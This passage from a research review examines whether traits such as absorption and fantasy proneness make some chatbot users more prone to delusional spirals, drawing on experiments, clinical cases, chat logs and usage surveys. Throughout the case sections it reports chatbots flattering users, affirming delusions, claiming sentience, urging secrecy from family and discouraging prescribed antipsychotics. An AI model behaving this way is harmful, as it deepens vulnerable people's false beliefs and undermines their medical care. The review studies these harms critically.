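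Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. After talking to the sycophantic one, people also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence, and they considered it unbiased. When the third experiment separated facts from validation, one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, and validation for most of the enjoyment. The effect of one-sided facts fits the number game, in which the choice of examples was enough to mislead people. Validation might matter more for whether people return to the chatbot.

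Similar effects appear when people discuss their own lives. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the sycophantic version became more convinced they were in the right.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) examines beliefs that are closer to delusions. In three experiments, 2,724 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. A version without safeguards raised belief by 13.7 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version had similar effects (11.9 and 12.9 points). Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate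 arguments cut the increase to 4.8 points.

The increases were easy to reverse. After raising some participants' belief in the first experiment, the researchers told them that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Their belief then fell by 17.7 points, to below where it had started. A real spiral might be harder to undo, since these participants had been more confident for only a few minutes and learned exactly what had happened.

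The experiment also suggests that belief rises faster in the invented example than it would for most people. For someone who starts at 50%, a rise of 13.7 points corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.75 for the whole conversation, or 1.06 for each of ten replies. At that rate, ten replies would raise a 5% suspicion only to about 9%. But 8% of the participants moved by at least 40 points towards the conspiracy theory. Some of this may be random variation in how people used the scale. If the rest reflects lasting differences between people, a study of absorption should try to explain those differences.

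### Eight weeks of persuasion and a one-point change

All of these effects come from conversations in which researchers chose the task. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject arose naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

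Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point of support for a specific proposal. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The covert chatbot contradicted its users, so the experiment did not test sycophancy. Also, 40% of the people assigned to it never saw basic income mentioned. But the results cast doubt on the assumption that each message adds to the effect of earlier ones. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for the topic later had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, but their opinions did not shift more.

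A user in a delusional spiral raises the subject himself, day after day, and discusses it at length, whereas the covert chatbot typically devoted 54 words per conversation to basic income. His situation is more like the open conversation. The small effect is therefore reassuring about most people's everyday use, but much less so about the few who talk to a chatbot about one idea for weeks.

None of these experiments appears to have measured absorption, fantasy proneness or hypnotic suggestibility. Two of them did test other characteristics as moderators:

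- Costello and colleagues found that people who were more inclined to believe conspiracy theories in general were harder to talk out of one. Trust in AI made no consistent difference, and political ideology mattered only in the first experiment.
- Velez and colleagues found a larger covert effect among people who trusted the chatbot (0.060 standard deviations, against 0.021 among the rest), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The strength of people's original opinions made no difference.

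### Where absorption or suggestibility could enter

Users' traits could affect at least four parts of the loop: how much weight they give to the chatbot's replies, how vivid the idea is to them, how long they talk, and how often they check with anyone else.

**Weight given to replies.** In the invented example, a user who gives each agreement a ratio of 1.5 instead of 1.2 reaches 75% instead of 25% after the same ten replies. If absorptive people gave replies more weight, the moderation claim would hold. In *Playing with the dials of belief*, Morrin, Deeley and Pollak (2025) describe chatbot replies as a kind of testimony and argue that a chatbot's settings, such as its memory and its manner towards the user, change how much weight that testimony carries. They also consider how susceptibility may vary with dopamine-related states in the brain. These states can come and go, unlike a stable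 trait such as absorption.

Dohnány and colleagues cite a study that measured how far a chatbot changed people's answers to general knowledge questions. People's belief that the chatbot was intelligent predicted this change better than their belief that it was conscious. So even if absorptive people do sense more feeling in a chatbot, they may not find it more convincing.

**Vividness.** A person who can picture his colleagues whispering about him may return to the thought more often, giving the chatbot more chances to agree. This could strengthen his belief even if he gives each reply no more weight than other people do. Fantasy-prone users might also raise an idea because it is exciting, long before they believe it.

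Hypnotic suggestibility could have a different effect. If a chatbot tells a highly suggestible user that she can feel its presence as a warmth in her hands, she may, unlike Helen, really feel it and take it as independent proof of what the chatbot said. But the chatbot's suggestion produced the warmth, so she would be counting the same evidence twice, much as the ideal reasoner does with her own opinions. Nobody has tested this with chatbots.

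**Time spent.** A user who gives each agreement a ratio of only 1.2 reaches 67% confidence after 20 agreements, not far below the 75% that a more trusting user reaches after ten. If absorptive people lose track of time and talk for longer, that alone could put them at greater risk. A longer conversation also gives the chatbot's earlier replies more chances to influence its later ones.

**Fewer outside checks.** Suppose the man, now 75% sure of the plot, asks a colleague about the lunch and hears that it was a last-minute plan. If he thinks a colleague would be five times more likely to say this when there is no plot, his belief falls to 38%. One good objection can therefore undo much of the effect of ten agreements, if he asks for it and takes it seriously. Dohnány and colleagues expect isolated people to be at greater risk partly because they have fewer such conversations. There is no comparable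 evidence that absorptive people have fewer friends or consult them less, but they might be less inclined to interrupt a gripping conversation to ask whether any of it is true.

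## What case reports and chat logs show about the people affected

Clinicians have described a handful of patients whose delusions grew in conversation with a chatbot. Researchers have collected about 200 other accounts and several hundred thousand messages. None of this material includes a score for absorption, fantasy proneness or hypnotic suggestibility. Some of it describes habits and beliefs that resemble these traits, along with many other possible causes of the person's illness.

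### Ms. A and her brother

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate, and had never been psychotic. She understood how language models work and had worked with them, but not with chatbots. After a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, she began using GPT-4o, partly for mundane tasks and partly to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years before, had made an AI copy of himself for her to discover.

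During another sleepless night, she gave the chatbot more details about her brother and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT replied that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces of him online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and certain that she could communicate with him. Her delusions cleared up with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after a week.

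Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She resumed long conversations with ChatGPT, which now ran on GPT-5 and which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. Pierre and colleagues acknowledge that these delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement.

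Lost sleep, the stimulant and heavy chatbot use preceded both the first episode and the relapse, but clear encouragement from the chatbot preceded only the first episode. The first episode may have made the relapse more likely, so the relapse doesn't show that the earlier encouragement was harmless. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* reports that Amandeep Jutla, an outside neuropsychiatrist, thought the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

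Ms. A resembles an absorptive user more than most of the other patients do. She asked for magical realism, explored a relationship with the chatbot "to see if the boy liked me", and said she had long been prone to "magical thinking". This last trait sounds more like magical ideation than absorption. Judging by the correlation Kállai and colleagues found, about two thirds of people in the top half for magical ideation would also be in the top half for absorption. Her self-description is therefore only weak evidence that she was absorptive, and she gave it after two psychotic episodes.

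Pierre and colleagues list many factors that might predispose someone to these delusions, including a willingness to suspend disbelief or deliberately engage in fantasy, which is close to absorption. They cite no evidence for this factor.

### Two manic episodes, with and without drugs

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. At a recreational event he took about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, a liquid psilocybin preparation, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He then slept about five hours in total over six nights. During this time he talked to GPT-4o at length for what he called "post-psychedelic integration" and came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected.

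The chatbot gave him some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. But it also wrote "Your brain isn’t fried. It’s finally unboxed", played down the possibility of mania and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that the emergency department had prescribed. He declined the drug, partly because of the chatbot's discouragement.

Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of the episode and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. There is better evidence that the chatbot interfered with his treatment. He recovered over about the next two months while staying off ChatGPT, but he also stopped taking psychedelics, slept normally again and received psychological treatment.

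In August 2026, clinicians reported the case of a Danish man in his twenties who took no drugs and had no personal or family history of mental illness. He had been using ChatGPT for his master's thesis. About three months before he went into hospital, he uploaded some 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. He found the answer so perceptive that he began writing to the chatbot much more.

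Over about four weeks, he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement dating back to the beginning of the universe. He thought the movement could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT encouraged these ideas and urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him. Eventually he contacted several politicians, and his family took him to hospital. His final diagnosis was a manic episode with psychotic symptoms. Seven months after leaving hospital he was well and had a full-time job.

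The man is sure that this would never have happened without ChatGPT, and the clinicians who reported the case agree. The timing partly supports this, since his heavy use began about a month before his family noticed a change. His smartwatch also recorded around eight hours of sleep a night, which makes lost sleep a less likely cause. But mania can begin before relatives notice it, and uploading 200 pages of a diary might have been an early sign. He was also under considerable strain, with a thesis to finish, a relative dying and both parents seriously ill.

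The report describes a man with ordinary interests, friends and a happy relationship. It mentions no earlier tendency to fantasy or absorption.

### A patient with a history of fantasy

The clearest case of something like fantasy proneness is a woman in her early forties whom her clinicians call Alice. An immigrant, she began using an AI storytelling platform to practise English. She invented a character loosely based on a real person she admired, and over about six months the story grew to include dozens of characters. By then the plots had turned from everyday relationships to demons, and she was spending eight to ten hours a day on the story.

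Alice then began to hear voices. At first they told her to do trivial things, such as sitting on the sofa, much like the dialogue in her stories. Within days she was sleeping only an hour or two a night and believed that demons wanted to harm her. She jumped from a first-floor balcony because the voices told her that this would divert danger from her child, and she was seriously injured.

Her clinicians noted that she had engaged in fantasy for many years, but also that migration had left her isolated and that she had "cluster A" personality traits, which include suspicion, detachment and schizotypy. Schizotypy could account for her psychosis, her fantasy life or both.

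Alice spent most of each day immersed in the stories for months, but she knew they were fiction until shortly before her admission. This fits the distinction between immersion and belief that Weisman and Luhrmann discuss. She came to believe the stories were real within days, around the time she almost stopped sleeping. A tendency to fantasy may have drawn her into the stories, while something else made her believe them.

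Alice's case reveals little about sycophancy, because the platform mainly continued a story at her request. It is also unusual, because reported cases typically involve delusions and not hallucinations, according to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026).

### What press reports add

When Hamilton Morrin's team at King's College London began studying these delusions, there were no published clinical case reports. The team therefore relied largely on the press. Its 2026 paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry* covers 20 media reports of grandiose, romantic and paranoid delusions, of which the grandiose were the most common, according to Sim, in *AI-Associated Delusions and the Dark Side of Chatbots*. In an analysis of about 15 cases, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions by design?*, identify three recurring themes:

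- a spiritual or messianic revelation
- a belief that the AI is sentient or godlike
- a romantic or other attachment to it

They propose a course in which a person first uses a chatbot for something practical and comes to trust its answers. The conversation then narrows to one theme, and the person's beliefs drift away from reality until the person acts on them. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues summarise the case of Allyson, a 29-year-old mother of two, who began by asking ChatGPT for marriage advice. She then asked whether it could reach other planes of reality, as with a Ouija board, and came to believe that her true partner was a "guardian" from one of them. Her question suggests she was open to the paranormal, but we can't tell from it how easily she becomes absorbed in a book or a film.

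Journalists look for striking cases and seldom have access to full medical records, so "no history of mental illness" may only mean that nobody mentioned one. Journalists reported that Eugene Torres, the accountant who came to suspect he lived in a simulation, had no relevant history. But *Lost in Delusion* (2026) describes what is evidently the same case, and records that the chatbot advised the user to stop taking prescribed medication and take more ketamine. A psychiatrist would want to know about both drugs, though neither shows that Torres was already ill.

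Sim writes that the study confirmed cases only in people who were already vulnerable. Press reports can't establish that only vulnerable people are affected either, because once someone has fallen ill, something in their life will almost always look like a vulnerability.

### 185 reports of harm

Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, provide the largest collection of cases so far. They analysed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. Affected users wrote 95 of the reports, and relatives, partners or friends wrote most of the other 90. Pairs of raters with clinical experience judged that 102 reports clearly described delusions. Of these, 58 involved grandiose beliefs and 47 involved a belief that AI was conscious. In 50 of the 102, the chatbot had validated the person's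 beliefs.

Among people reporting their own experience, 55% had an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, although only 8% had been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. Of all reports, 32% mentioned an earlier diagnosis, but this figure is misleadingly low because the form for relatives and friends didn't ask about one.

Other risk factors may also have been underreported. Only 16% of the reports mentioned lost sleep, 9% mania and 23% intensive use, which the researchers defined as use during most waking hours or repeated sessions lasting at least eight hours or overnight. The form for relatives and friends had no specific question about any of these, so they appear only if someone thought to mention them. Isolation appeared in 84% of the reports from relatives and friends, whose form had a question about it, but in only 31% of users' own reports.

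Of the 185 people, 36 used a chatbot for creativity or leisure. This is the nearest thing to a sign of absorption, but the category is too broad to infer much from it about a person's imagination.

In most of the 86 reports that gave a start date, the harm began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released its over-agreeable update and gave ChatGPT memory across conversations. Product changes, growing use or publicity might explain why cases cluster in these months. Absorption is a stable trait, so it cannot explain the timing, but it could still have influenced who was harmed.

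### The chat logs of 19 users

Unlike questionnaires, chat logs record what people wrote at the time. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot. Mehta and colleagues used essentially the same collection to study how users and chatbots influence each other. Some of the logs came through the Human Line Project, and some of the users had appeared in the press, so the same people may appear in the logs, the 185 reports and the press cases.

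The researchers described 28 kinds of message, and a language model scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it matched each description. For most descriptions, a score of 7 counted as a match. To check the labels, the researchers judged 20 messages for each description themselves. The last column of the table shows how many of the model's matches in that sample they confirmed.

| Kind of message | Share of messages | Matches confirmed |
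|---|---:|---:|
| **Chatbot attributes grand significance to the user or the chat** | 37.5% of chatbot's | 4 of 13 |
| **Chatbot restates what the user said** | 36.3% of chatbot's | 3 of 9 |
| **Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient** | 21.2% of chatbot's | 13 of 14 |
| **User expresses a delusion** | 15.5% of user's | 8 of 12 |

According to one chart in the paper, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, while the introduction says more than 80%. Both figures are probably too high, because they include messages that only restate what the user said, which need not involve agreement or flattery, and because the researchers rejected most of the "grand significance" labels in a sample. The finding that chatbots often presented themselves as sentient is more reliable.

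More than 45% of all messages matched a description of delusional content, but that description included treating the chatbot as a being instead of a tool, which Peters argues people can do without being deluded. The averages may also reflect a few users more than the rest, because one user accounts for 31% of the messages and two account for 48%.

The researchers also examined which messages preceded longer conversations. For each kind of message, they fitted this equation:

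*log(messages remaining) = a + b × (1 if the message matches, 0 if not) + c × (fraction of the conversation completed)*

Here *e* to the power of *b* is how many times longer conversations continued after a matching message than after other messages. They continued more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot. They also continued longer after chatbots claimed to be sentient.

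This doesn't show that such messages keep people talking. At the halfway point, a conversation of 1,000 messages has 500 left, while one of 14 has only 7. Because the equation compares messages at the same fraction of a conversation, any kind of message that occurs mainly in long conversations will appear to prolong them. Moore and colleagues accept that romance and talk of sentience could be either a cause or a result of heavy use.

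Of the messages the researchers could match to a specific chatbot, more than 80% came from conversations with GPT-4o. But *DelusionEval* (2026) found that newer chatbots still behave in the ways associated with delusional spirals. It used 677 test conversations built from the transcripts of 18 people who had reported such spirals.

The logs contain some signs of imaginative involvement. At least 5 of the 19 users engaged in fiction or role play:

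- One discussed science fiction and came to think they were a character with supernatural powers.
- One wrote a screenplay and fell in love with the chatbot after it played a recurring character.
- One engaged in repeated sexual role play.
- One planned a wedding with a character that the chatbot was playing.
- One wrote stories about cosmology and eventually identified the chatbot with a mystical being from them.

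Others talked about physics, mathematics or inventions.

The researchers selected only people who had come to harm, so the logs can't show whether fiction or role play increases the risk. Five of the 19 people (26%) wrote fiction or role-played, but the share could be just as high among equally heavy users who came to no harm.

### What the records contain and what they leave out

The table shows the nearest substitutes for a measure of the three traits, along with other possible explanations and some of the remaining gaps.

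| Case or collection | Resembles absorption or fantasy proneness | Other possible explanations on record | Not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ms. A** | Self-described magical thinking; request for magical realism | Lost sleep, stimulant, bereavement, possible mania | How easily films or books absorbed her |
| **Shah and Morrin's patient** | A "spiritual awakening", but only after drugs | Several drugs, almost no sleep, debt, bereavement | Imaginative habits before the drugs |
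| **Danish man** | Nothing before the episode | Mania, illness in the family, thesis | Imaginative habits |
| **Alice** | Many years of fantasy | Insomnia, isolation, cluster A traits | Whether earlier fantasies had felt real |
| **185 reports** | 36 people used chatbots for creativity or leisure | Earlier diagnoses, isolation, lost sleep, mania | Drug use; whatever people did not mention |
| **19 users' logs** | Fiction or role play by at least 5 | Trauma, drugs and earlier diagnoses in some logs | Clinical assessments; most of life offline |

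### Weighing the other explanations

Mania is the strongest alternative explanation to absorption, because it can produce grandiose ideas, racing thoughts and nights without sleep in people of any temperament. The Danish man had a manic episode, as did Shah and Morrin's patient, and Ms. A may have had one. In another case, parents discovered that their daughter had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, whose replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. Her manic symptoms cleared within three weeks, but she became depressed about two months after first seeking help, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. The chatbot may have influenced her beliefs without causing the illness.

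**Lost sleep** preceded both of Ms. A's episodes and accompanied those of Alice and of Shah and Morrin's patient. It was also part of the case Caldwell and Ho (2025) describe in *Machine madness*. According to *Lost in Delusion*, their patient was a 41-year-old man who used AI heavily at work, took hormone supplements and had already had a drug-induced psychosis. If absorptive people lose track of time and stay up talking to a chatbot, absorption could cause the lost sleep, so the two aren't always competing explanations.

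**Drugs** are a convincing explanation for Shah and Morrin's patient and a plausible contributor for Ms. A, but they can't explain the Danish man's case. **Grief** clearly shaped what Ms. A believed, though many bereaved people use chatbots without becoming deluded. **Isolation** may have mattered for Alice, but it isn't necessary for delusions to develop, since the Danish man had friends and a girlfriend. Isolation can also result from heavy chatbot use or from the illness itself.

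Schizotypy is especially hard to separate from absorption because Kállai and colleagues found that the two tend to occur together. A researcher who found high absorption scores among people with AI-associated delusions would need to check whether schizotypy explained the scores.

**Undetected illness** is difficult to rule out in anyone's first episode. Clinical records can help because they may show problems that began before the chatbot use. In the largest search so far, cited by Moore and colleagues, Olsen and colleagues searched psychiatric notes and found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. But all of them were already psychiatric patients, so the search is little help in estimating how often previously healthy people develop such delusions.

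### Why heavy use is not evidence of an absorptive trait

Pierre and colleagues suggest that "immersion" in a chatbot, which means choosing to spend time with it over other people, may be a warning sign. People might do this for many reasons. A manic person may write all night because she doesn't feel tired, a lonely person because nobody else is awake, and an absorptive person because she can't leave a gripping story. All three could meet the definition of intensive use in the 185 reports.

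Chatbots themselves can also prolong use. Shah and Morrin's patient called his conversation never-ending because the computer could always reply. In the chat logs, chatbots sometimes ended their replies by suggesting that the user explore an idea further.

Timing can help show which explanation fits. Absorption changes little over time, so an absorptive person should have become immersed in books, films or daydreams long before using a chatbot. Alice's history fits this pattern. The Danish man began using the chatbot more intensively after he was impressed by its assessment of his diary, which looks more like a developing illness, a response to the chatbot or both.

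Researchers could ask recovered patients and their families about the patients' absorptive habits earlier in life, then compare the answers with those of users who came to no harm. Comparing patients with equally heavy users would show whether absorption matters beyond the hours people spend with a chatbot. But if absorption does harm mainly by increasing those hours, that comparison would hide its effect, so researchers would also need to compare patients with chatbot users in general.

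## What surveys and usage data show about vulnerable users

Unlike case reports, surveys and usage data include people who haven't come to harm, so researchers can use them to compare vulnerable users with others and estimate how often conversations go wrong. The main studies of this kind measured current symptoms, signs of crisis or the chatbot's behaviour. None measured absorption, fantasy proneness or hypnotic suggestibility.

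### Young adults at elevated risk of psychosis

Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 for *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*. They recruited participants in July 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

The study measured psychosis risk with the brief version of the Prodromal Questionnaire, which lists 21 experiences that can precede a psychotic illness. Respondents mark the ones they have had and rate how distressing each was. The ratings add up to a distress score, and the study placed anyone who scored 20 or more in the "elevated risk" group. This cut-off is provisional. A clinician is more likely to find a high scorer at risk, but the score is not a diagnosis, and most people who score 20 or more will probably never develop a psychotic illness.

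Buck and Maheux excluded 7 people who skipped too many of these questions and 44 who failed an attention check. That left 267 people at elevated risk (28%) and 685 at low risk. Similar shares of both groups had used generative AI (90% and 88%). Among users, those at elevated risk used it more often and were more likely to see it in a human role.

| What users reported | Elevated risk (241 users) | Low risk (605 users) | Odds ratio |
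|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Using AI several times a day** | 22.0% | 9.9% | 2.56 |
| **Six or more conversations a day** | 18.0% | 9.5% | 2.10 |
| **Last using AI on the day of the survey** | 42.7% | 30.5% | 1.70 |
| **Sessions of more than 30 minutes** | 13.3% | 10.4% | 1.32 (not significant) |
| **AI as a therapist** | 46.5% | 22.0% | 3.08 |
| **AI as a romantic partner** | 6.6% | 2.6% | 2.62 |
| **AI as a friend** | 50.6% | 28.9% | 2.52 |
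| **AI as a companion** | 46.9% | 33.4% | 1.76 |
| **AI as a sexual partner** | 2.9% | 3.1% | 0.92 (not significant) |

An odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. In the elevated-risk group, 53 people used AI several times a day and 188 did not, so the odds were 0.28. In the low-risk group, 60 did and 544 did not, so the odds were 0.11. The odds ratio is therefore about 2.56, but the share of people using AI several times a day was only 2.2 times as high in the elevated-risk group.

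Absorption could do harm by making people lose track of time. The elevated-risk group opened chatbots more often but did not clearly stay longer. This is weak evidence against the idea, since the data are compatible with both slightly lower odds of long sessions and doubled odds (0.84 to 2.08). People who lose track of time are also poor judges of how long they spent.

Higher distress scores were correlated with more use of every kind, most strongly with use for emotional support (*r* = .33) and much less strongly with use for automating tasks (.15) and learning (.14).

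### Delusion-like experiences with AI

The survey also included 16 statements about delusion-like experiences involving AI. Depending on the statement, 13% to 31% of the elevated-risk group agreed, compared with 3% to 15% of the low-risk group. For example, 28% of the elevated-risk group and 9% of the low-risk group agreed that AI can reveal that they are special or powerful. The figures were 25% and 8% for AI communicating things only they can understand, and 17% and 3% for AI giving them facts about how others are working to harm them.

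Agreeing with some of the statements doesn't necessarily suggest anything like a delusion. The one that most people agreed with describes AI as an attempt by powerful people to control the world, which someone could believe for political reasons without ever using a chatbot. The low-risk group was also much larger, so it accounted for 53 of the 121 people who agreed that AI can reveal how special they are.

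Agreement with the statements correlated at .40 with the distress score. Part of this correlation may be circular, as may also happen when an absorption questionnaire asks about sensing presences. Someone who suspects that people are plotting against them could report that suspicion both on the risk questionnaire and in an answer about AI. Buck and Maheux acknowledge that their measures may overlap in this way.

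The survey was cross-sectional (it measured everything at one time), so it can't show whether psychosis risk leads people to use chatbots heavily, heavy use produces symptoms, or a third factor leads to both. Absorption could be that third factor, but so could loneliness or lost sleep. People labeled "elevated risk" may not have been at risk before they used chatbots, because someone who became suspicious during months of conversations with a chatbot would now score above 20.

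If psychosis risk comes first, the results fit a version of the usage claim that replaces absorption with psychosis risk. The survey can't test the moderation claim because it didn't measure how sycophantic each person's chatbot was.

### OpenAI's estimate of 0.07%

The most widely quoted estimate about ChatGPT users, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), is that about 0.07% of weekly users, and 0.01% of messages, show "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania". Augustin and colleagues multiply the first figure by 800 million weekly users and get about half a million people.

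To make the estimate, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide to the signs of such emergencies, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and looked for the signs in real conversations. It published no error rate for this detection, but explained that finding most real cases means accepting some false alarms, which matter a great deal when real cases are rare.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 of every million weekly users are really having such an emergency. A detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags only 0.054% of everyone else would flag 160 people correctly and 540 incorrectly. That is 700 in a million, or 0.07%, and more than three quarters of them would be false alarms. A detector could also underestimate the number of emergencies if it misses many people, for instance because a grandiose delusion about physics looks like an ordinary question about physics.

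The weekly estimate can include ongoing cases, so it is not an incidence rate, which counts only new cases over a set period. A woman who is manic for three weeks and uses ChatGPT throughout could be counted in all three, and a man who has had schizophrenia for 20 years could be counted every week he uses it. Multiplying the estimate by 52 would therefore not give a yearly total.

The figure is based on signs that users show, whatever ChatGPT replies, so it includes people who were already ill and people whom ChatGPT persuaded to see a doctor. It therefore doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how many of the same people would have shown such signs without ChatGPT.

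OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer figure. It warned that later measurements might not be comparable because its methods would change. In October 2026, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues still cited the 2025 estimate in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*.

### A count from medical records

Bergson and colleagues searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, written between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients with a psychotic disorder (0.013% of the total) whose notes described chatbot use that made the psychosis worse. They write that this "converges" with OpenAI's estimate, apparently because 0.013% is close to 0.01%. The resemblance is a coincidence, because their figure is a share of patients over more than three years and OpenAI's is a share of messages. The true number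 of affected patients could be much higher, since clinicians can only write down chatbot use that they hear about.

The comparison between patients is more informative. Seventeen of the 28 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 (18%) among patients with psychotic disorders who used AI in neutral ways, such as looking for recipes. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. The difference could also arise because clinicians ask more about possible triggers when someone first becomes psychotic.

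A patient having a first episode may already have had symptoms before using the chatbot. Using the categories that Torous and his co-authors proposed, the raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and set off new ones in only 3. Three cases are far too few to test whether absorption helps to explain such cases.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at what the chatbot does as well as what the user writes. They randomly sampled about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. One Claude model screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the remaining 110,233 on several scales from "none" to "severe", so that no researcher had to read them.

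One scale measured "reality distortion potential", the potential for a conversation to give the user false beliefs. A severe rating meant the chatbot had explicitly confirmed delusional beliefs or supplied fabricated information, typically with little objection from the user. In one example from the instructions, the chatbot tells a user that messages from their dead mother are real and that they should follow her financial advice. In another, it encourages someone who wants to invest their life savings based on the moon's phases. The second user may simply be wrong, so not every severe conversation involves anything like psychosis.

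Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. OpenAI's figure of 0.07% is almost the same, but it is a share of users and depends on their symptoms, whereas the 0.076% is a share of conversations and depends mainly on the chatbot's behaviour.

The 0.076% rate for severe cases is approximate. When the researchers compared the model's ratings with a person's, 74% matched exactly and 96% were within one level. An error of one level matters because moderate cases are about five times as common as severe ones, at about 1 in 245 conversations according to Anthropic's summary of the research. If the model rated a tenth of the moderate conversations as severe, those errors would make up more than half of the conversations it rated severe.

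The ratings measure potential harm, not confirmed harm. But 0.048% of conversations also showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief or acted on one, for example by confronting a supposed conspirator. When users rated these conversations, they gave a thumbs-up more often than average. People whose beliefs have become distorted may therefore not report a problem in a survey.

### Which users were in these conversations

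Sharma and colleagues also rated four characteristics of the user:

- **Vulnerability:** distress, crisis or isolation, severe in about 1 in 300 conversations.
- **Attachment:** a strong emotional bond with the chatbot, severe in about 1 in 1,200.
- **Reliance:** needing the chatbot to get through the day, severe in about 1 in 2,500.
- **Authority projection:** treating the chatbot as a superior whose judgement overrides one's own, severe in about 1 in 3,900.

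Vulnerability, reliance, attachment and authority projection were all associated with a higher risk of distortion. The potential for distortion rose most steadily with vulnerability and reliance, while signs that it had happened were most strongly linked to attachment and authority projection. These results combine distorted beliefs with distorted values and actions, such as sending a partner a message the chatbot wrote and then regretting it, so they don't show which characteristic matters most for false beliefs alone.

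The links may also be partly artificial, because the same model rated both the user and the chatbot from the same transcript, and both have more chances to show something worrying in a longer conversation.

None of the four characteristics is a good proxy for absorption. Vulnerability, as defined here, depends on what is happening in someone's life, so a calm, happily married novelist could be highly absorptive without being vulnerable. Absorptive users could feel a companion's presence more vividly and become more attached to it, but a fantasy-prone person might be expected to attach to a character with a name and a backstory, and users were mostly attached to the AI system itself and only occasionally to such characters. People who want these characters may use companion apps instead of Claude.

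The researchers told the model not to count fiction or role play as reality distortion when the user knows it isn't real. Helen's ghost story would therefore count only if she began to believe the ghost was real. This sensibly separates immersion from false belief. But the researchers looked at each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't follow people who wrote fiction with Claude and see how many later came to believe it. That would be the most useful comparison for studying absorption.

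### How psychosis risk could pass for absorption

If a survey found more delusions among absorptive chatbot users, absorption might not be the reason. Absorptive people also tend to score higher on schizotypy (*r* = .40 in the Hungarian study by Kállai and colleagues), so they may be at higher risk of psychosis. This is called confounding, where a variable linked to both the supposed cause and the outcome makes one look like the cause of the other. In the diagram below, an arrow means "contributes to" and a dash means "tends to occur with".

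- **Confounding:** absorption — psychosis risk → delusions
- **Direct effect:** absorption → delusions
- **Indirect effect:** absorption → psychosis risk → delusions

The next table uses invented numbers to show how confounding alone could link absorption to delusions. Delusions develop in 50 of every 10,000 users at elevated psychosis risk and in 10 of every 10,000 others, and absorption doesn't change either rate. But 40% of absorptive users are at elevated risk, compared with 20% of the rest.

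| | Cases among users at elevated risk | Cases among other users | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **10,000 highly absorptive users** | 20 of 4,000 | 6 of 6,000 | 26 |
| **10,000 less absorptive users** | 10 of 2,000 | 8 of 8,000 | 18 |

The absorptive users have 44% more cases, although absorption itself has no effect. Each column compares people at the same level of psychosis risk, and the rates within each column are identical.

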